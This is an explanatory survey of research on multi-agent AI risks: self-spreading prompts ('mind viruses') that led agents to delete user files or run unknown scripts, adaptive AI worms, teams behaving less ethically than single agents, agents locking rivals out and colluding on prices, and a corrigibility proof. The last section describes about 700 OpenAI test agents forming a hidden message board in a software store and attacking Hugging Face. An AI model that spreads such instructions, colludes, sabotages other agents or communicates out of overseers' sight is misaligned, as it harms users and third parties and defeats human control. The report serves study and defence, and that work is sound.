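Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The AI supremacy virus infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents failed to write it into memory.

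The viruses could greatly change the agents' work. A team of Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls. A team of Gemini agents dropped its tasks for "AI liberation" and wrote scripts to make the idea persist on the machine. Agents with harmful viruses often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started without one. Seriously harmful actions were rare. The most aggressive was an attempt to send commands to the cloud service hosting the agents, which occurred in one of 20 trials.

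This setting provides weak evidence of contagion, however, because the first agent did much of the spreading itself. When the researchers let it contact only one other agent, which could contact the rest, few agents adopted the idea.

### Passing a virus down a chain

The second setting tested repeated transmission. Two agents with no previous contact could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation, so the virus could survive only in the agent's files. They then woke any newly infected agent and paired it with a clean one.

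One of those files was an identity file, which described the agent's character and aims. This followed the design of OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. Each agent could edit its identity file, and the software inserted the file into the system prompt every time the agent woke.

In the chain, some of the viruses from the coding team died out, while others kept spreading but lost most of their meaning. The researchers then developed new versions in the chain. Many of these also changed meaning as they spread. One began as a call for American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux. Asking for exact copying helped other versions keep their meaning over many hops.

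The researchers also tested viruses that carried an action instead of a belief. Four actions spread steadily from hop to hop on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly marking a user's saved work, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an unknown installation script. An attempt to spread the theft of secrets failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

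The table shows how often these viruses reached the next agent, depending on where the carrier had stored them.

| Carrier | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Stored it in the identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Stored it in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

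The 88% is the share of infected agents that kept the virus in their identity file, not the infection rate. Weighting the two success rates by these shares gives an average success rate of about 50% per meeting, so the virus would keep growing only if each infected agent met more than two clean agents on average. With four such meetings, R would be 2, and immunity in half the population would stop the virus.

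Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from whether the carrier passed the virus on. Agents that had stored it outside their identity file often overlooked it on waking or dismissed it. When a carrier did pass it on, the next agent caught it about 71% of the time if the carrier had stored it in an identity file and about 55% of the time if it was in another file. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of where the virus was stored, since agents that kept it out of their identity file may have been less convinced by it to begin with.

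In runs of 20 hops, some agents altered the text before saving it, and a few of the surviving versions infected more agents than the original. The test was very artificial, because the researchers cleared all other files between hops to make the changes easier to track. But it shows that selection can make a virus more infectious without anyone directing it.

### Which agents resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action viruses. When the researchers put one in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so with an empty identity file. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was infected by the action viruses about as often as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. More capable models are therefore not reliably more resistant, and a model that rejects a harmful belief may still follow harmful instructions.

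Infection rates rose when the identity file was empty and fell when agents had programming tasks to do. The tasks helped mainly by distracting infected agents, which worked on leftover project files instead of spreading the virus. A strong personality was not enough to protect an agent, as one with the character of a pirate accepted the installation script and promised to pass the text on. Agents became more suspicious when the researchers described the connection as a social network.

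Many of the viruses used the same odd language about resonance, persistence, consciousness and "nodes" that must align. Most of this language came from the model that wrote the viruses, which used it before any selection for spread. Removing it made the harmful ideas spread less well on average, but had little consistent effect on the action viruses. The researchers suggest that the language may make a harmful idea more acceptable, or that models may associate it with spreading a message.

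### A short warning

The most effective protection was one paragraph added to the identity file, with no tuning of its wording. It explained that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea.

With this warning, the action viruses stopped spreading. Warned agents often also cured infected ones by persuading them to clean up their identity files. Cures reduce R further because they shorten the time an agent stays infected. One agent rewrote its file to explain how the virus had misled it and to advise consulting others when unsure.

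The researchers then tried to develop viruses that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 versions over 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first new agent, and the best spread to that agent only about 5% of the time. A successful virus in these experiments had to give clear instructions for spreading, which are what the warning describes.

This is good evidence that the kind of virus they could make fails on one model. Their method relied on a language model that tended to state openly that the text must be copied. They accept that a subtler text, or one that got an agent to ignore its standing instructions, might succeed.

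### Did anything like this happen on Moltbook?

To test a more natural setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, where a virus had to spread through public posts. Some posts infected a first agent, but that agent's own posts diluted the virus with so many other topics that they infected no other agents. Only a hybrid with an ordinary computer virus partly succeeded, using an installation script that overwrote the agent's identity file. It spread from one agent to another about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, and failed on Haiku.

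They also searched the real Moltbook, using 1.4 million posts collected up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts, from about 400 accounts, that looked like attempts to start a mind virus. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at matching intervals, urging agents to promote a forum and copy the invitation. Some agents did so, but the copying stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. The copies had not led to further copies, so R was well below 1.

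A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular among people, who may have spread it from agent to agent. The search looked for explicit language about spreading, so it could have missed ideas that spread without such language.

### Bias that a reader would not notice

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of content that has no visible connection to its effect. Language models have arbitrary associations, so a model that keeps thinking about a certain number may become more likely to name a certain animal. They tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and picked those with the strongest effect for each of ten animals.

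They then arranged six agents in a chain and instructed the first to love one of these numbers and spread that love. Afterwards, they asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

In the lion test, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as normal and the sixth 3.1 times as often, averaged over the ten chosen numbers. Random numbers also raised the rate, so part of the increase came from talking about any number at all. Compared with random numbers, the chosen numbers raised the rate about twentyfold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

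Weckbecker and colleagues found that passing numbers between agents had a small effect on honesty. They chose numbers that made a model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, and passed them along a chain of three agents. The third agent scored 74.6% after the best "truthful" number and 73.3% after the worst "deceitful" one. Openly instructing a single agent to behave badly had a much larger effect, lowering its score from 78.7% to 63.4%.

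Filtering is harder here because a message about a number contains no forbidden request and no mention of lions. Rewording the message may not help either, since the effect does not depend on exact phrasing. A warning against requests to copy something might also fail if an agent only kept mentioning the number. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the bias would evade filters, but they do not test any. In their experiment the first agent talked constantly about its favourite number, and a monitor could flag that as strange without knowing the number's effect.

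Using a mix of models should help contain the bias, because the link between a number and an animal differs from one model to another. The bias also weakens at each hop, whereas a virus that agents copy exactly can be as strong at the tenth hop as at the second.

### Adaptive worms

Language models can also carry out the attacks in a computer worm, a program that breaks into one machine after another and copies itself to each. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they used would stop them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to study each machine and work out an attack for it.

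Researchers released a self-copying AI agent on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, over as many as seven generations. It ran an openly available model on the machines it had captured, so no AI company could have cut it off. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws made public after the model's training had ended.

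WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (August 2026) describes a laboratory test of 32 models by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University. Eleven of the models copied themselves when given prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed.

None of this was an outbreak, and at the end of July, Limacher (2026), in *AI Worms*, an article for the security company InfoGuard, knew of no documented AI worm outside the laboratory. The Toronto-led experiment shows that a worm can adapt and replicate on a network full of known weaknesses. It does not show that the worm would do as well against defended networks, or that it could stay hidden, since Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of concealment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also separates what was shown from what is inferred, and notes that dividing up networks, isolating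 machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws would still block the worm's paths.

The closest thing to a real-world case involved messages rather than break-ins, on the German programming wiki where agents had been leaving one another notes. When an administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent directed readers to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report.

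The notes and the backup page are observations, but the article also interprets the episode as an infection that needs only a flow of text between agents. To show that it was an infection, investigators would have to find agents that changed their behaviour after reading the notes and then wrote notes that changed other agents' behaviour. Many agents given the same hard task might look for the same way out without influencing one another. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that agents picked up methods from one another.

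Still, the backup page shows how a harmful instruction or idea could keep spreading after the agents that carried it have stopped running. An agent's run may end within hours, but new agents can keep reading a page for weeks.

### Resistant agents or mild conditions?

Much of this evidence supports the sceptics. On Haiku, a one-paragraph warning that costs almost nothing to add stopped every virus the researchers developed to get past it. One leading model resisted without a warning, and about 2,000 attempts on Moltbook produced no clear epidemic. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the current risk real but limited.

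The lack of outbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because attackers have had little reason to start one. Agents on a team often share a machine, so controlling one of them may be enough. On a social network, flooding the site with posts is easier than persuading agents to write them. Self-spreading text becomes useful when an attacker can reach the agent with valuable permissions only through several others, which may happen in companies that give specialised agents separate jobs. Those agents would also be reading messages from colleagues, which they trust more than posts by strangers.

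An established contagion could also be hard to remove. Resetting half the agents does little if the other half reinfect them the next day. A warning helps more than a reset because it still protects the agent after its files are clean.

The chain experiment measured how well the warning protected agents one meeting at a time. A larger trial could give the warning to a quarter, half or three-quarters of a few hundred agents running on several models, release a harmless virus, and test whether it stops spreading when the warned share is near the predicted threshold of 1 − 1/R. If stopping the virus required warning a much larger share, the likely causes would be clusters of unwarned agents or changes in the virus's text that made warned agents miss it.

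## Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

A group of agents can behave badly even when none of them has received a harmful instruction. Whether it does depends partly on which properties carry over from the members to the group. A group can't reach the internet if none of its agents can, but it may have a whole password even if no single agent does, because each agent may hold a part.

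Anderson argues that many safety properties fail to carry over from single agents to groups, and gives an example from November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harm once it was spread over many agents. The hackers did this on purpose, but several experiments have tested whether groups also go wrong when nobody intends it.

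### One agent against a team

The most direct comparison comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

In ten of the tasks, the agents were consultants writing a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had achieved through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and fake stories drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

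Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a seven-point scale. This was partly because they refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

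The transcripts suggest that dividing up the work was partly to blame. An agent assigned only a financial projection did not consider whom the plan might hurt, whereas a single agent handling the whole problem always did. Agents busy with their own tasks also ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns by email, and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself but approved the strategy anyway.

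The researchers repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

So better training of the individual model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on two kinds of task. On the third, the newer model improved both by the same amount, which left the gap in place, although a team on Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than a single agent on Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap for OpenAI's models. This is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 Mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

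These results provide part of the evidence needed for the second view, that groups can acquire aims of their own, because a model that behaved well alone behaved worse in a team. But the teams pursued the client's goal rather than a new one. They overlooked a limit that a single agent would have respected, which fits the accident view better.

### Agents that confirm one another and cannot stop

Agents also made poor reviewers in a less structured test. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to trip up six agents that had email accounts, chat channels and lasting memory. One researcher emailed two of the agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account, and each took the other's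 agreement as further confirmation. If the warning had been true, the impostor would have controlled that chat account, and the agents would have trusted the impostor's answer.

The researchers also started a loop by asking two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than the 27 million used by Anthropic's group of 45 bug-hunting agents. The two agents started a project of their own, a protocol for coordinating agents, and one set up a background job to keep checking for messages. The loop is worrying because both agents were doing as they had been told, and neither had a reason to stop.

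An apparent loop can also have a human cause. The researchers got the idea from an earlier incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop talking, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Three agents and one server

Agents working for different people may have conflicting instructions, unlike agents in a team, which share a goal. Anthropic tested this by asking three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, which ran on a shared server. Each copy had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

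Copies of every model soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own programs so that the others would leave them alone. Some runs ended when one agent shut out the rest, and others when all but one gave up. In runs that reached a truce, the agents recognised that their orders conflicted and agreed on a way to settle the matter. Many then apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

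With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Anthropic suggests that these models kept escalating because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that restraint does not increase with capability, since agents on its Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. The 98% figure describes only how runs ended, so it leaves out these earlier lockouts. A more capable agent can take forceful action sooner, and even a brief lockout could do harm on a real company's server.

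Agents can also end a conflict peacefully by settling among themselves a question that their users should decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

### When each agent looks after its own user

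Agents that get along can still harm outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market normally have a strong reason to undercut one another. Suppose four sellers charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 25 × 5 = 125. A seller that cuts its price to 14 could win every customer and earn 400. But if the others match the cut before customers switch, each earns only 100, so nobody gains from cutting.

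The agents began colluding almost as soon as they had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion, because fully competitive sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price. How far prices stayed above 10 would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not report it.

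Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied the same tension between individual and common interests in much larger groups. They did not ask a model for every move. Instead, each model wrote complete strategies, which became short programs that could play without it. Half of the instructions asked for a "collective" strategy and half for an "exploitative" one. The programs then played three games of 20 rounds, choosing in each round whether to cooperate:

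- In the public goods game, a player can keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep an extra unit.
- In the shared resource game, players harvest something that regrows, such as fish. If all take a modest share, each gets two units a round, or 40 in total. If all take as much as they can in the first round, each gets four and nothing is left.

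When every player had an exploitative strategy, newer models tended to produce worse results than older ones. In the public goods game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies earned the minimum possible, while those using DeepSeek R1's did well. In the shared resource game, groups using strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst outcome unless most players had collective strategies. Mixed groups did better with strategies from the older Llama 3.1 and Mistral. But only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best possible result at every group size, from 4 to 256 players.

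Claude may have done both best and worst because it followed its instructions more faithfully. Its collective and exploitative strategies differed sharply, whereas Mistral's were almost the same. Strategies meant to help the group did not always succeed, though. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in larger groups in the collective risk game, partly because some of its strategies assumed a schedule for contributing that nobody had agreed on, then punished the other players for missing their turns.

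Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude, saw how well others did, and tended to copy the successful ones. The table shows which attitude was most common at the end and how much of the possible gain in welfare the population achieved.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Welfare | Groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative | 20% | Exploitative | 12% |
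| Collective risk | Exploitative | 52% | Exploitative | 20% |
| Shared resource | Collective | 73% | Exploitative | 5% |

Large groups did worse because each player's choice has less effect on that player's own payoff. Someone who contributes one unit to the public good gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and then do so well that others copy them. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

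The simulation assumes that users can see one another's results and switch freely, and its agents cannot talk to each other. In most runs, no type reached 75% of the population, so the winner was only the most common type. The exploitative agents were also following instructions, so the result shows competition rewarding users who ask for selfish agents more than it shows good agents forming a bad group.

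### Why more suspicion is not the answer

Making agents more suspicious could protect them from being misled or exploited, but it could also make groups worse at using what their members know. In Anthropic's tests of trust, more suspicion would have helped an agent catch a lying scout, but it would also have made groups even less likely to believe the one member who knew a decisive fact.

Suppose a lone report that contradicts everyone else is false 80% of the time in one workplace and 5% of the time in another. An agent that always believes such reports is right 20% of the time in the first and 95% in the second, while one that never believes them is right 80% and 5% of the time. Believing half of them at random gives 50% in both. An agent can do well in both only if it can tell which workplace it is in, for example from a colleague's record.

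Training agents to resist hostile agents can also have side effects. Anderson reports that a Claude model lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training meant to help the model in business and to make it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

### Agents that would each accept correction

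An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to allow this. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a person who approves good actions and blocks bad ones is worth 6, so the agent waits. If the person is right only half the time, waiting is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent acts at once.

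In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that two agents that are each corrigible alone may bypass their overseer when together. In their model, each agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. The agents and the overseer all benefit equally from a good outcome. The agents may disagree about which actions are good, but each knows what the other believes.

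Let an agent's belief about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On its own, the agent is willing to wait if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how erratic the overseer's decisions are. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it is confident enough to act, and below it the agent switches itself off.

With two agents, the proof turns on how much difference one agent's action makes when the other acts too. If the other's action is worth u₂ alone and both actions together are worth f, that difference is

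z = f − u₂.

The agent is willing to wait if its belief about z passes the same test. When f is the sum of the two values, u₁ + u₂, z is u₁, the value of the agent's own action. The other agent then has no effect on the decision, so corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. This also holds for more than two agents.

The guarantee fails when the value of two actions together differs from the sum of their separate values. Suppose the two together are worth 0.15 more than that sum, and an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4 alone. If it expects the other agent not to act, it waits, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action adds 0.55, so it acts without asking.

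In a fuller example, two agents each handle an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table shows what the first agent expects from each choice.

| First agent's choice | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
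|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent prefers to wait only if the second switches off. Otherwise, waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects would lose money. The second agent would wait if the first did, but prefers to act if the first acts. So both launch their campaigns without asking. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither agent would want to change on its own.

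### How far the proof reaches

Agrawal and colleagues call the case where values add up a knife-edge, meaning that any departure from it can break the guarantee, but a small departure breaks it only in a narrow range of cases. If the two actions together were worth 0.01 more than the sum of their separate values, instead of 0.15 more, only an agent that expected its own action to be worth between 0.49 and 0.5 would stop waiting. The advertising agents, at 0.48, were also already close to the 0.5 limit.

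The definition of an incorrigible group is also strict, because a single bad equilibrium is enough to make a group incorrigible. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval, and 3 if both act without it. Both outcomes are equilibria, since neither system gains by changing its choice alone, and the worse one makes the group incorrigible. If the systems could communicate, they might agree to wait, but one could also lie about its plans.

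Even a single agent is corrigible only under certain assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post about a closely related model, shows that corrigibility can fail if the game repeats, the person makes mistakes or asking lowers the payoff. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 6 and acting 2. If asking lowered the payoff by 5, waiting would be worth only 1, so the agent would act. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, work out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and the person to remain corrigible. So groups need not fail, but their designers can't assume corrigibility.

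Nobody has shown that language-model agents weigh approval this way. The proof is most useful as a reason to look for problems where agents' actions interfere with one another and each agent distrusts the others' plans.

### Were these groups built to fail?

One possible objection is that the researchers created the problems they found. Anthropic gave its agents incompatible orders and the power to lock one another out. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which harm was profitable, and the visitors in *Agents of Chaos* were trying to make the agents fail.

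Anthropic answers that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the conflict test. Two departments can easily give contradictory instructions, and nobody told the agents to fight. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single realistic counterexample is often enough to reveal a weakness. Such a counterexample is a good reply to the claim that a group must be safe because its members are, but it doesn't show how often groups fail in practice. Many of the attacks in *Agents of Chaos* failed. For example, one agent refused to publish a message designed to make other agents send out their identifiers and post false warnings.

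The objection is weakest against Shen and colleagues, who gave a single agent the same profitable but harmful tasks as the teams. Temptation therefore cannot explain why the teams did worse. Anthropic's conflict test has no such comparison. Researchers could add one by giving the same contradictory orders to three human programmers, or by repeating the test with ordinary workplace controls, such as accounts that cannot lock out colleagues and a manager who answers questions. If those controls stopped most of the fighting, the main problem would be how the agents' work was set up.

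## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents

Unlike the groups that researchers set up in the experiments above, the group that attacked Hugging Face formed on its own, in July 2026, among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started on separate tests. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues give the fullest account of what the agents wrote to one another. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI's technical report has more detail on how the company had trained the agents and what happened before and after the attack.

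### Impossible tasks and a shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks cannot be solved through the specified flaw, which the test's designers did not intend. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

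OpenAI had blocked the agents from the internet but let them install software from an internal store called Artifactory. All the agents used the same store and could see one another's activity there. They could also create folders in it and write messages in the folder names, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers get, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

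### The earlier boards

The agents began leaving notes for each other during training. On 12 May, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and allowed the tests to resume the next day. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

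The model kept what it had learned after the wipe removed the messages. The research model behind most of the attack had gone through part of its training while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, had increased sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for such communication. Agents could therefore create the new board without any surviving messages from the old one. Agents running on the same model met the same obstacle and found much the same solution.

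### From one request to 1,200 agents

On the evening of 8 July, one agent worked out that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents' activity in the store, so it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

| Time | Agents taking part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953 |
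| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

The board gained 52 agents in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three. If it had kept multiplying at the first rate, it would have had about 2,800 agents after six hours, so its growth does not look like a contagion with a steady branching number. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

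A note on a board can also reach every agent that looks, whereas an email in a chain reaches only the agents it is sent to. The number of newcomers therefore depends more on how many agents go looking than on how many each member contacts. In this case, most of the agents that went looking were stuck and had enough budget left to search.

Contagion and a shared cause both played a part. Another board had appeared in the same store about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The first made the earliest known one on 9 July but never received a message in it. The second made one about five hours later, and its version spread. Another agent then inspected a mailbox of this kind, copied it, and eventually collected 124 entries in its own.

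The agents understood one another easily. Others replied to PHASEONE10841's request even though it was so terse that it would have confused an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of them ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The jump from 20% to over 90%

Hugging Face was at first a side project involving about 20% of the active agents. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 learned that the site hosted a restricted dataset of AI agents' attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent known as 38148c found working logins left exposed on the internet and posted them. Agents then tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, mostly without success.

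Early on 11 July, the agent 38148c found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data that they should have kept private. Another agent reproduced this and posted its confirmation. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and over the next few hours participation rose above 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Some of these participants may have helped only briefly. By the afternoon, most of the board's messages concerned Hugging Face.

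The confirmation gave every agent a better reason to join, so participation could have jumped even without a tipping point, in which each agent joins because others have. Suppose each agent joins once its estimate of the attack's chance of producing something useful reaches a threshold, and the agents' thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. If the confirmation raises every agent's estimate from 10% to 45%, participation jumps from 20% to 90%, even if no agent pays attention to how many others have joined.

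The transcripts could help show whether agents joined because they read the confirmation or because many others had already joined. Researchers could compare agents that read the confirmation when few had joined with agents that read it when hundreds had. If both groups joined at the same rate, that would point to the confirmation as the cause. Wijk and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Managers, owners and vetoes

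About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

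However, other coordinators emerged to lead the attack on Hugging Face instead of this manager, and they divided the work into what the agents called lanes. About 90% of assignments came from agents other than this manager, so shutting it down would probably have left most of the organisation in place.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that the whole team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what agents had done in similar cases, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none, and went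 ahead.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A veto once made the group behave better. An agent wanted to email a researcher to request access to a dataset, using an account on a computer the agents had broken into, but it asked the board first. Agent 38148c, whose discoveries had let the group into Hugging Face, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

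### Recruiters and sacrifices

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them. The manager with the large budget appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had little budget left and talked them into volunteering. One volunteer had to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. After a different agent told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds", the volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

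Many volunteers had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen the answer by cheating. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by five percentage points each. The group gains 15 expected passes, and the agent gives up 0.02 of its own. It would volunteer if it valued another agent's pass at more than 1/750 of its own. These sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of group loyalty than they seem.

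They are also hard to explain as favours that agents expected others to return. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, but these made up a very small share of the messages. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had shut down, when nobody could repay them. The investigators also noticed no free riders. At least one volunteer gave in to pressure despite having a very large budget left, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

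### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain logins or other shared resources | 66 |
| To explore in the hope of finding something | 44 |
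| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
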